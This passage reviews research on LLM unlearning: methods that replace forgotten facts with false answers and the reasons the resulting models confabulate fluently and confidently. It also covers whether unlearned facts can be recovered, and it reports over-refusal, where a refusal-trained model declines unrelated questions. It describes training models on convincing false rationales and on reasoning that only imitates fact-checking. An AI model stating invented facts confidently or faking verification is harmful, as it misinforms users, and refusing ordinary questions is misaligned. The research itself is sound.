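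These are the main results for removing 20 authors from Llama-2-7B. Apart from the first two rows, they are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Forget quality | Cleanness indistinguishability | Model utility | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | $2.2 \times 10^{-20}$ | 0.00017 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0032 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
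| NPO | 0.68 | $1.5 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| "I don't know" targets | 0.37 | about 0 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

AltPO clearly leads in the two columns for text quality, but its lead in forget quality is much less certain. NPO's 0.68 is also far above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the gap between the two methods is smaller than the spread of 0.10 that Mekala and colleagues report across AltPO's runs. With 10 authors to remove, the two methods score almost the same, with 0.26 for AltPO and 0.24 for NPO.

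The comparison may also slightly understate how well NPO can perform. Mekala and colleagues tuned every method, but they chose the settings by forget quality and model utility. Another setting might have given NPO more readable answers about the forgotten authors with slightly lower forget quality.

When the experiment was repeated on Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller and newer model, AltPO again had the highest forget quality, 0.51 compared with 0.12 for NPO, and its forget utility was again 0.86. But its cleanness indistinguishability was only 0.000028, which means its text was easy to distinguish from the retrained model's using this test. The other methods scored even lower.

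### Is it enough to train on false answers?

AltPO makes the false answer more likely and the true one less likely. Mekala and colleagues tested whether it needs to do both. Their ablation study gives these results, again for 20 authors:

| Training on the forgotten questions | Forget quality | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the false answers, with cross-entropy | $2.2 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.87 |
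| Raise the false answers, with a DPO-style loss | $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.95 |
| Raise the false and lower the true, with cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Raise the false and lower the true, with DPO (AltPO) | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Training on the false answers alone hardly improved forget quality, although the models still wrote sensible text. The simpler loss in the third row, which has no limiting mechanism, made about half of the answers incoherent or inconsistent with the question.

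Some of the forget utility figures vary within the paper. NPO scores 0.52 in the ablation table but 0.20 in the main results table. Another version of the ablation, in the appendix, gives the model in the first row above 0.97 instead of 0.87. Mekala and colleagues don't explain the differences. AltPO scores well above NPO on either figure, but by a much smaller margin in the ablation table.

False answers alone may have done so badly because forget quality depends on TOFU's prepared wrong answers. Training on "florist" makes "florist" more likely, but "civil engineer" may remain far more likely than those prepared answers, which the model never saw in training. The model could then give the false answer when asked and still fail the test.

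Mekala and colleagues write that training on false answers with cross-entropy closely matches Eldan and Russinovich's approach. The resemblance is fairly loose, because Eldan and Russinovich did not have complete answers as targets. Still, the ablation shows that similar training can leave a model easy to distinguish from a retrained one.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MEOW*, also train only on false answers with cross-entropy and use no retained data, but they got a very different result. They report a forget quality of 0.63 when removing 20 authors from the chat version of Llama-2-7B.

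In one method, a separate language model writes several false answers, called inverted facts, for each true one. For "The kitty likes to memo", the inverted facts are that the kitty likes to meow, to fish or to dance. Training on many contradictory versions of a fact is expected to make the model less tied to the original.

Gu and colleagues then select among the inverted facts with a score they call MEMO. They cut an answer off at regular intervals, have the model continue from each cut, and measure how much its words overlap with the missing part. A high average overlap means the model already tends to produce that answer. They train on the inverted facts with either the highest or the lowest scores.

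This selection might explain part of the difference from Mekala and colleagues' ablation, but so might stronger training. Model utility fell from 0.62 to 0.51 in Gu and colleagues' work, while in the ablation it stayed at 0.63. Training that changes the model more would probably disturb both the forgotten facts and the ones it should keep.

The two papers' numbers are also hard to compare, even for the same method. For NPO with a term for retained facts, Gu and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.29 and a model utility of 0.53, whereas Mekala and colleagues got 0.68 and 0.64 after searching for good settings. False answers alone can apparently be enough in some set-ups, but it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

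Gu and colleagues openly seek false answers. They use "hard unlearning" for refusals, blanks and nonsense, and "soft unlearning" for incorrect but understandable answers. They aim for soft unlearning because they think refusals and nonsense would greatly harm the experience of people using a general-purpose model. Their tests measure forget quality, model utility and general language ability, but they don't count the false answers.

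### Substitutes without a question-and-answer list

A developer can also take the substitute from the model's own next-best guesses. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) call an early version of this idea deliberate imagination in *UNDIAL*. They are concerned that models reproduce training text exactly, and that larger models reproduce more of it. *UnStar* (Sinha, Mandal and Kankanhalli, 2024), which used the method as a comparison, describes its target as the model's own output with the logit of the original token reduced by a constant.

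Suppose that after "Her father is a" the model considers three professions, with these invented logits, and the constant is 10:

| Token | Original logit | Original probability | Adjusted logit | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 6.0 | 0.93 | −4.0 | 0.001 |
| lawyer | 3.0 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.62 |
| teacher | 2.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.38 |

The model then trains toward the last column. This target keeps some uncertainty between "lawyer" and "teacher", whereas a written alternative answer names only one of them. But almost all the probability is now on false professions, because the adjustment lowers only the true token. It adds no preference for saying that the father's profession is unknown.

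According to Mekala and colleagues, Dong and colleagues apply this to every noun, so they don't need GPT-4 to find the names specific to a text. But many nouns have nothing to do with the secret. The next-best guess would also replace a noun that any reader could predict from the sentence.

For RWKU, Jin and colleagues had the original model write both true and fabricated descriptions of the public figures. One of their methods uses DPO with the fabricated text as preferred and the true text as rejected, much as AltPO does with answers. Mekala and colleagues point out that this version has no term for facts the model should keep, and they added one partly to stop the fabrications from spreading.

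RWKU's word-overlap score doesn't separate such inventions from honest refusals, since both can score zero.

### Training the model to justify a false answer

Some methods, such as UnStar, also pair each wrong answer with a justification that makes it sound right. In Sinha and colleagues' example, the true fact is that Harry Potter studied at Hogwarts, but the model learns that he studied at Ilvermorny because it was the premier wizarding school in North America.

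The method has the language model rephrase the question about Harry's school in many ways and suggest wrong answers. Since the prompt asks for twenty words similar to the correct one, the suggestions include "Enchanted Academy", "Sorcery School" and "Wizarding University". A similarity check removes wrong answers that are too close to the truth. For example, if the question is whether the historian Benedetto Varchi was Italian, the check should remove "No, Varchi was from Italy".

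Sinha and colleagues then ask the model the rephrased questions. When it still gives the true answer, they have it write a rationale for a wrong one, with an instruction to "make it sound convincing", and fine-tune it on the question, the wrong answer and the rationale. If that doesn't work, they generate harder versions of the question and try again.

The resulting answers don't agree with one another. In the paper's examples, the name of Harry's school is Mystic School, but the school where he learns magic is Arcaneum, and he attends classes at Magical Academy. One of the training rationales places Magical Academy at Mystic College. A user would have to rephrase the question to notice the contradiction.

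Sinha and colleagues want to remove only the link between Harry Potter and Hogwarts and keep everything else about him. Their model still describes him as the central character of the series and names Ron and Hermione as his best friends. But it also uses "Hogwarts" to complete a sentence about a boy with a burning forehead scar walking towards the great hall. The link may therefore survive in prompts that don't ask where Harry studied.

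Unlike the other papers, UnStar includes a measure aimed at invented answers, called hallucination avoidance. This is the share of answers about forgotten people in which the model declines and says the information is unavailable. Sinha and colleagues calculate it on a separate dataset of real people from Wikipedia. UnStar scores 83 on a scale where 100 is the highest refusal rate among the methods they compare, so the score doesn't mean that the model declined 83% of the questions.

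The result is surprising for a method that trains on wrong answers, and the Harry Potter examples do little to support it. All five unlearned answers in the paper's main table name an invented school. Gradient ascent got the top score for hallucination avoidance and zero for response quality, so GPT, the judge, may have counted some unreadable answers as refusals. Without a separate count of false answers, the score is weak evidence that UnStar avoids confabulation.

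Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer, so a model may reach the forgotten answer in its reasoning and then refuse to state it. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) measured this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with questions about real public figures. Training the model to end with "I don't know", while leaving the reasoning unchanged, cut its accuracy on the forgotten questions from 80% to 5%. But the score for how much the reasoning revealed fell only from 0.79 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means the knowledge is fully present.

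CiPO therefore replaces both the answer and the reasoning. It first prompts the original model to write a false answer that changes every fact and is no longer than the true one. In a second prompt, it presents the false answer to the model as true, instructs the model to believe it, and asks for confident reasoning that leads to that answer.

One of their examples asks for the author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The correct answer in the version of TOFU they use is Wei-Jun Chen, and the false answer is Shun-Lin Kao. The false reasoning names Kao, continues with "Wait, let me confirm the birth date", and then states that the date is right. It also gives him a literary genre and two book titles. Training on this text thus teaches the model to imitate checking a fact, although no checking takes place.

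After some ordinary fine-tuning on these texts, CiPO moves on to a preference loss. In each round, the current model answers the forgotten questions, and its latest output becomes the rejected text:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_t|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the false reasoning with its false answer, $y_t$ is the current model's own output, and the vertical bars give each text's length in tokens. Dividing by length matters because reasoning can vary widely in length. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much higher the false text should score than the model's own output. AltPO's loss compares the model with its original version, but this one doesn't, because Li and colleagues want to avoid tying the new model to one that can still give the answer.

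Unlike AltPO, which always rejects the true answer, CiPO rejects whatever the model currently writes. If the model has already replaced Wei-Jun Chen with another invented author, CiPO still pushes it toward Shun-Lin Kao. Other terms in the loss continue training the model on the false texts and on material it should keep.

Li and colleagues found that the initial fine-tuning on false texts caused almost no forgetting without the preference step. This agrees with Mekala and colleagues' ablation and makes MEOW's result look more unusual. The full CiPO method cut accuracy on the forgotten questions about public figures from 80% to 32%, while accuracy on the retained questions rose from 79% to 81%. The model that learned to end with "I don't know" answered only 10% of the retained questions correctly, so it had become much too ready to refuse.

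After unlearning with CiPO, the model still correctly answers about a third of the questions it was meant to forget. The judge marks each answer only as correct or incorrect, so we can't tell from the accuracy figure how many of the other answers were confabulations and how many were refusals.

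## Why are the false answers fluent and confident?

Relabeled models usually write a fluent sentence containing an invented fact, although a model that has lost its knowledge of someone could instead produce gibberish, hedge, or say that it doesn't recognize the name. Researchers have tested parts of the explanation, and the rest is inferred from how the training works.

"Confident" can mean that an answer is worded without hedges such as "perhaps" or "I'm not sure", or that the model gives the answer a high probability. A model can easily word an answer confidently without giving it a high probability.

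### Fluency comes from the targets

The substitute targets are text that a language model wrote or predicted, so they are already close to what the model would say. For a target token with probability $p_t$, cross-entropy training pulls on the token's logit with a strength of $1 - p_t$. These probabilities are invented, for the false answer "Her father is a florist":

| Token | Probability before training | Strength of the pull |
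|---|---|---|
| Her | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| father | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| a | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| florist | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Training on the substitute target mostly changes the profession the model names and hardly changes its grammar. The updates also shrink as "florist" becomes more likely. Gradient ascent, by contrast, also makes ordinary words such as "father" and "is" less likely, and its updates against them grow as their probabilities fall.

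Some evidence for this comes from the AltPO experiments, where Mekala and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the probability that an answer about a forgotten author was not gibberish. With 20 authors to forget, the average probability was 0.96 for the retrained model, 0.94 for AltPO and 0.72 for NPO.

But grammatical targets can't be the whole explanation, because "I don't know" is grammatical too, and the model trained on such answers scored only 0.68. This fits the argument that a target unlike the model's usual answers requires larger changes to the weights, although no experiment in the AltPO paper measures those changes. The amount to forget also matters, since all three methods scored 0.95 when the model had to forget two authors instead of 20.

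AltPO's answers were just as fluent when the plain Llama-2-7B wrote the alternatives. GPT-4o mini judged 94% of these answers coherent and consistent with the question, compared with 88% in the usual setup. Text from a closely related model is apparently similar enough to keep the answers fluent.

### A single label hides the doubt

Eldan and Russinovich used only the top-ranked token at each position as the training label. Suppose that, after the name change, the original model continues "Jon studies" with "law" 30% of the time, "art" 25% and "medicine" 20%. The label is "law", just as it would be if "law" had 99%. The loss, $-\log p_{\text{law}}$, is lowest when the model gives "law" a probability of 1, so training pushes a 30% prediction toward certainty.

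Training on the full list of probabilities would avoid this. If $q_i$ is the target probability of token $i$, the loss becomes $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$, which is lowest when every $p_i$ equals $q_i$. If the target for "law" were 30% and the model already gave it 30%, the loss would not push that token's score up or down.

Keeping only the top token also removes every continuation that regularly comes second. If an admission of ignorance such as "unknown" had a 15% chance after many names but never ranked first, it would never appear among the labels, even across thousands of training examples. This follows from the procedure, but Eldan and Russinovich don't report how often such phrases ranked second.

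Their probability tables give mixed evidence about what happens to the model's uncertainty. After "Harry Potter studies", several ordinary continuations became more likely at first. "Abroad" rose from 1.5% to 4% in the first 20 steps, and "hard" from 1.5% to 3% in the first 80. By step 100 both had fallen to zero while "the" kept rising, as one would expect if training favoured a single continuation.

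On the prompt about the headmaster's tower, by contrast, the probability became less concentrated. The original model gave 72% to the first piece of "Dumbledore" and 28% to the first piece of "McGonagall". After 80 steps, the probability had spread over the beginnings of many names, including 11% for "F" and about 4% each for "H", "L" and "R". This is probably because the labels differ from passage to passage. A token that follows a name might be "Jack" in one block and a different name in another, so the model can learn a spread of possibilities from labels that each contain only one.

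A reader would not see this spread. The model has to write some token, and once it has written "F", it completes a surname and continues the story about that person. The finished sentence doesn't show that "F" had an 11% chance. So the wording can be as firm as before even when relabeling leaves no answer with a high probability.

### More alternatives lower the probability but not the tone

Training on complete answers raises the same problem, so AltPO uses several alternative answers per question. Mekala and colleagues warn that a model trained on only one alternative may repeat it confidently and misinform people.

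They tested different numbers of alternatives for 20 forgotten authors. Self-confidence in the table is the probability the model assigns to its own responses about those authors.

| Model | Self-confidence | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.99 | $2.2 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| Retrained | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| AltPO, 1 alternative | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| AltPO, 2 alternatives | 0.83 | 0.10 |
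| AltPO, 5 alternatives | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| AltPO, 10 alternatives | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Self-confidence falls steadily as the number of alternatives rises, which supports the idea that a single target produces more certainty than several. Forget quality changes less regularly and peaks at five alternatives. NPO has the lowest self-confidence, but some of its responses are nonsense, and assigning a low probability to nonsense is not much of a success.

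The retrained model's training data contained nothing about the 20 authors, yet the model gives its responses about them a probability of 0.89, slightly more than AltPO with one alternative. High confidence in a false answer therefore doesn't require relabeling. The retrained model was trained on 180 other invented authors, and it learned to answer questions about each of them with definite facts. It probably answers questions about unfamiliar authors in the same way.

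The numbers are probably average probabilities per token rather than the chance of repeating a whole answer, because 0.89 would be remarkably high for a complete sentence. If so, a 20-token answer would have a probability of $0.89^{20}$, or about 10%. At 0.65 per token, it would have a probability of about 0.02%.

Even when a model assigns a lower probability to its answer, it still doesn't say that it doesn't know. Two of the five alternatives for Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father make him a chef, so a model that reproduced these proportions would give "chef" a 40% probability. Mekala and colleagues generate responses greedily, always choosing the most likely next token, so this model would answer "chef" every time. A chatbot that sampled its words at random might name different professions in different conversations. In both cases, the user would read a plain statement about the father's job.

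Mekala and colleagues suggest handling this later by filtering out low-confidence answers. The filter can work only if answers about forgotten people score lower than true answers about everyone else. The average of 0.78 is well below the 0.99 for answers the model had learned, but averages don't show how much the two groups overlap. Scores would separate the groups even less well after training on one alternative.

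### Forgetting as an average over other lives

Liu and colleagues try to include doubt in the training targets. Their task, targeted unlearning, is to make a model forget one person while keeping everything else it knows, including other facts in documents about that person. For example, the model should forget that the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born at Rantzau in Holstein, but still know where Rantzau is. When asked about him, it must also say that it doesn't know instead of making up facts.

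Their method starts from a causal description of how people write about Wattenbach. It has three variables:

- $X$ is the text so far, such as "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of".
- $Y$ is what comes next.
- $E$ is the set of facts about Wattenbach, simplified here to his year and place of birth.

In the real world, $E$ is (1819, Rantzau). One can also imagine a different Wattenbach, for whom $E$ is (1923, New York).

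The facts ($E$) influence both the text so far ($X$) and its continuation ($Y$). For example, someone who knows them writes "1819" and then "Rantzau". A variable that influences two others is called a confounder, and it makes them correlated even if neither causes the other. Liu and colleagues treat unlearning as removing the part of the connection between $X$ and $Y$ that runs through $E$.

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that these two lives are the only possible ones and are equally likely. If a writer reports the facts, the year 1819 identifies the first life, so the next word must be "Rantzau". But if someone writes "1819" whatever the facts are, the year no longer helps to identify the life, and "Rantzau" has a probability of only 0.5. In causal notation, setting the text by hand like this is $do(X=x)$. The backdoor formula gives the resulting probability:

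$$p(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\, p(E=e)$$

The formula averages the probability of the continuation over every possible set of facts $e$, weighting each set by its probability $p(E=e)$, which does not depend on the text. An ordinary prediction would use $p(E=e \mid X=x)$ instead, so the 1819 in the text would count as evidence for Rantzau.

Liu and colleagues give equal weight to the life stories of all real people. But a language model can only predict facts it has learned, and the ones it has learned about Wattenbach are true, so the researchers take the alternatives from the lives of other people.

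They replace Wattenbach's name in the text with another, such as Paul Marston, and ask the original model to complete a passage about Paul Marston. The instruction to write about Marston matters because the text may still contain facts about Wattenbach, such as his year of birth, that conflict with the new name. They then change the name back in the predictions by moving the probability of "Paul Marston" to "Wilhelm Wattenbach".

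Without this last step, the unlearned model can answer about the replacement instead of the person in the question. In one test that used famous people as replacements, Liu and colleagues replaced the French actress Dany Robin's name with Donald Trump's. Asked for Dany Robin's birth name, the model answered that Donald Trump's birth name is Donald John Trump.

The main version repeats the procedure with 20 names and averages the 20 lists of probabilities, which gives the teacher distribution. The new model, called the student, trains to match it at every position in Wattenbach's Wikipedia page. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher distribution $\hat p$ and the student's $p_{\theta'}$:

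$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) = \sum_y \hat p(y) \log \frac{\hat p(y)}{p_{\theta'}(y)}$$

The loss is zero only when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. If the teacher assigns a town a probability of 4%, the student is trained toward 4%, whereas training with that town as the only label would push its probability toward 100%.

The Harry Potter method's name change is the special case of this framework with only one replacement person. The theory gives a reason to use more, but the method departs from it slightly in practice. Its 20 names are random names from GPT-4, because Liu and colleagues found that little-known names made the model forget better. Some of these names may belong to nobody in the model's training data, in which case the average is partly over the model's guesses about unfamiliar names rather than over real people's lives.

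The framework also assumes that earlier text influences the continuation, but sometimes the reverse is true. In "Germany is the birth country of", the person named next probably determined which country the sentence mentions. Liu and colleagues expect this to be rare in their data because most Wikipedia sentences about a person begin with the name. For other documents, they suggest first rewriting the text in that style.

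They also assume that facts about everyone and everything else stay fixed. This should protect facts about Rantzau, because only Wattenbach's name changes and the model still predicts using its usual knowledge of German towns.

### How averaging could bring out "not known"

An invented example shows why using many replacement names might lead to abstention. Suppose that, for each replacement person, the original model gives a different birthplace a probability of 0.8, "not known" a probability of 0.15, and other words the remaining 0.05.

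| Names averaged | Each person's birthplace | "Not known" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Each name makes a different birthplace likely, but every name gives "not known" the same probability. With six names, "not known" becomes the most likely answer, although it wasn't the most likely for any one person.

In general, if each birthplace has probability $b$ and "not known" has probability $u$, abstention becomes the most probable answer once the number of names exceeds $b/u$. With $u = 0.01$ instead of 0.15, that would take 81 names, and more if several people had the same birthplace. If "not known" had no probability to begin with, as with AltPO's alternatives, which are all definite claims, averaging could never produce it.

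Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation in words. They write that averaging over names flattens the distribution and that responses such as "I don't know" then emerge.

### What happened on 100 real people

WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning), a dataset about 100 real people, was built to test the method. It excludes anyone whose Wikipedia page had 2,000 or more views a month, because knowledge of a celebrity is spread over too many documents to remove without damaging the model. GPT-4 wrote questions from each person's page, and the dataset includes only those that the chat version of Llama-2-7B could already answer. Each person needed at least four such questions to be included.

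This left 476 questions about the people to be forgotten. Another 1,826 are about things linked from their Wikipedia pages, such as Rantzau, and 493 are about unrelated famous people.

Two judge models, GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, classify each answer about a forgotten person as either giving specific information or indicating that the information is unavailable. The table gives the share each judge put in the second group, along with GPT-4's rating of answer quality from 0 to 1. A false answer can get the highest quality rating if it is fluent and relevant.

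| Method | Unavailable (GPT-4) | Unavailable (Llama) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Training on refusals | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Harry Potter method, re-implemented | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| One name, with the other changes | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 20 names averaged | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The method with 20 names abstains far more often than the re-implemented Harry Potter method, which uses only the name change and leaves out the reinforced model. But most of this difference appeared with just one name, once Liu and colleagues had added the instruction about the replacement person and changed the name back. In these results, averaging over 20 names increased abstention by only two percentage points, but raised answer quality from 0.63 to 0.86.

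Another experiment suggests a larger role for averaging. Liu and colleagues varied only the number of replacement names. For each number, they did 30 runs, combining five pairs of people to forget with six sets of replacement names. Abstention increased with the number of names, both in answers drawn directly from the teacher distribution and in the trained student's answers. Overall performance also improved, with fewer unusually bad runs. Some names may work better than others, and averaging over several may reduce the effect of a bad choice.

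Still, the invented table above can't be the main explanation for abstention if one name is enough to reach 82%. The student abstains even though it trains only on Wikipedia pages, where "I don't know" must be very rare. A simpler explanation is that Llama's chat training had already taught it to decline some questions about unfamiliar names, and the new training makes Wattenbach's name look unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues don't test this, but they did find that removing the instruction to use the replacement person's facts increased fabrication, possibly because the targets then keep more of the real person's facts.

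The abstention figures can also overstate how often a model admits ignorance. Gradient ascent scores 0.69 even though the quality of its answers is almost zero, so the judge must have counted a lot of gibberish as admissions of ignorance. This is less of a concern for the 20-name model, whose answers are much better. But the judge's instructions also count a claim that the person doesn't exist or is fictional as unavailable information. Such a claim is false for a real historian, and some of the 84% may be claims of this kind.

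Liu and colleagues write that the method indicates missing information for over 90% of questions in their main text, but 84% in their appendix. The higher number may come from their main chart, which rescales the scores so that the best method gets 100.

The paper also includes sample answers about Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist, historian and poet. When asked about his professions, the model trained with the re-implemented Harry Potter method called him a Swiss-Italian mathematician, physicist and engineer, and added the dates 1684–1743. The version with one name called him a Swiss-Italian physician, naturalist and philosopher. The version with 20 names apologized that it couldn't find any information on a person of that name and suggested that the name might be misspelled. The model trained on refusals described him as a 17th-century physician and alchemist.

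Across all the methods and learning rates that Liu and colleagues tried, abstention had a correlation of 0.84 with forgetting the true answers. This is unsurprising, since a model that declines to answer reveals nothing. Its correlation with model utility was −0.63, so models that abstained more about the forgotten people tended to do worse on other subjects. For example, the model trained on refusals also refused many unrelated questions. The 20-name model avoided most of this damage even though its training included no material about other subjects.

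### A retrained model is more certain than the average

When Liu and colleagues had a model forget 20 of TOFU's invented authors, the version that used one name had a higher forget quality than the version that averaged over 20 names, meaning it was harder to tell apart from the retrained model.

A retrained model makes a definite guess even when it doesn't know the answer. TOFU's truth ratio shows this by dividing the average probability of the wrong answers by the probability of the right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retrained model doesn't know the answers to two questions. On the first, it gives the wrong answers an average probability of 0.30 and the right answer 0.10, for a ratio of 3. On the second, it happens to give the wrong answers 0.05 and the right answer 0.25, for a ratio of 0.2. An averaged model might give every answer 0.15, so both of its ratios would be 1.

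This is roughly what Liu and colleagues observed. With 20 names, more of the truth ratios were close to 1, while the retrained model and the one-name version had more extreme values. Forget quality therefore penalizes the averaged model for being less certain than the retrained one. The retrained model's greater certainty agrees with the self-confidence of 0.89 that Mekala and colleagues measured for theirs. Tuning a method for forget quality on TOFU thus pushes it toward producing a model that makes confident guesses about people it was never trained on.

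Liu and colleagues had to adapt the method for the comparison. They replaced the authors' book titles as well as their names, but kept the meaning similar, so that *Shale Stories* became *Slate Tales*. Even someone who has never heard of *Shale Stories* can guess that it has something to do with rock, and the unlearned model should be able to guess this too. They also report each method at the point in training where its forget quality was highest, so all of these scores are best cases.

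### Do general accounts of hallucination apply here?

Language models that haven't been through unlearning also invent facts, and researchers have proposed several explanations. Applying these to relabeled models is an inference, but the results above fit some explanations better than others.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Developers who want high scores will then end up with models that guess. The paper proposes taking points off for wrong answers. With a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, guessing raises the average score only if the chance of being right is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, the penalty is three points, and a model with a 40% chance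 of being right loses 1.4 points on average by answering.

This could explain why the original Llama makes up facts about people it doesn't know, a habit that carried over into the Harry Potter labels. It doesn't explain why unlearned models make up answers more often than they decline to answer. Coherent inventions and coherent admissions of ignorance rate equally well on both the familiarity score and AltPO's judge, so neither test favours guessing. The training loss does, because when the target is "florist", "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer like any other.

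Another explanation is fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that when a question is unfamiliar, a model tends to imitate the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. If those answers were definite facts, it produces something that looks like a definite fact. If they were "I don't know", it is more likely to say that.

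TOFU fits this account closely. Its questions are about fictional authors, so they are all unfamiliar to the original Llama, yet every answer in the fine-tuning data is definite. On this account, the retrained model should confidently invent facts about the authors left out of its fine-tuning data, and it does. On WPU, Liu and colleagues start from a chat model that has had no such training, and their unlearned model mostly abstains. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A cleaner test would be to add some unfamiliar authors with "I don't know" answers to TOFU's fine-tuning data and check whether the retrained model still invents facts.

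Relabeling doesn't match the account perfectly, because the model knows the true answers when training begins. The questions become unfamiliar only as it forgets those answers, if they do at all. But the later stages of training could well have the same effect, since the model keeps seeing definite answers to questions it can no longer answer correctly.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signals inside Google's Gemma 2 models that a name is familiar. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, and found that some features respond to familiar names and others to unfamiliar ones. When they strengthened the "known" features, the chat model made up facts about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss, while strengthening the "unknown" features made it decline questions about familiar people.

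*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for a familiar name switch them off. The model can therefore give a false answer when it recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known one that he didn't write.

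The same may be true of a relabeled model. The training replaces what follows Harry Potter's name, but it may leave the name familiar to the model. Llama would then give a nationality and some professions instead of declining to answer. In the 20-name model, Varchi's name seems to have become unfamiliar, since the model replied that it couldn't find anyone of that name. Llama may not work like Gemma or Claude, though. One could check by finding its features for known names and measuring how strongly "Harry Potter" activates them before and after relabeling.

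## Is the true answer gone, or covered by the false one?

A relabeled model that answers that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was a florist may still retain the fact that he was a civil engineer. Suppose the model gives "florist" a probability of 60% and "civil engineer" 35%. If it generates greedily, it will output "florist", and the user won't see the probability it gives to "civil engineer".

A model could still retain the true answer even if it gave that answer a tiny probability. The probabilities come from the last of many layers, so a small change in the late layers could make "engineer" less likely while the earlier layers still retrieve it. Further training could reverse that change. The AltPO ablation is at least consistent with this, since models trained only toward the false answers still had a forget quality close to zero.

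### What counts as removing a fact

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguish between removing a fact and making it harder to access. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948. Suppose one model was trained in our world and another in a world where the year was 1949. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody should be able to tell from the final weights which world a model comes from.

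In symbols, $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ is the weights after the original training, and $U$ is the unlearning procedure. Removal means that

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess. General knowledge is enough to rule out a World Health Organization that is a million years old.

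Under this definition, relabeling can leak the true answer through the false target. Suppose the only possible answers are 1948 and 1949. If the truth is 1948, the false target must be 1949, and if the truth is 1949, it must be 1948. The final weights therefore depend on the truth, and anyone who knows that the target was false can work out the answer. With $n$ equally likely answers and one false target chosen at random, the target reveals $\log_2 \frac{n}{n-1}$ bits. That is the whole answer when $n$ is 2, but only about 0.001 bits when there are a thousand possible professions. For most questions, then, this leak hardly matters compared with whether the original association survives.

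### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a model with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They make a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain it on the true facts in one part of the set, $T$, and test it on the rest, $V$.

For example, $T$ might include the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and $V$ the release of the arcade game Pac-Man in 1980. The first date doesn't help anyone work out the second. If retraining on $T$ brings back the Pac-Man date, the model must still have had it. Retraining on $V$ itself would be less informative, because the model might be learning those facts again.

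Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Three datasets covered facts from pretraining: dates of 20th-century events, questions from the general-knowledge exam MMLU, and a filtered set of questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on another 157. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so it wouldn't have been enough for the model to avoid one particular wording.

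The comparison covered three methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. RMU disturbs the model's internal activity on prompts about the forgotten subject. Random Incorrect Answer (RIA) is a simple form of relabeling that writes a sentence for every wrong option and trains on all of them. For Juan Carlos, the sentences would give the year as 1971, 1973 and 1978.

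The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% for all three methods, among models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. This overstates how many facts survived, because guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would still have kept 83% of the original's advantage over guessing.

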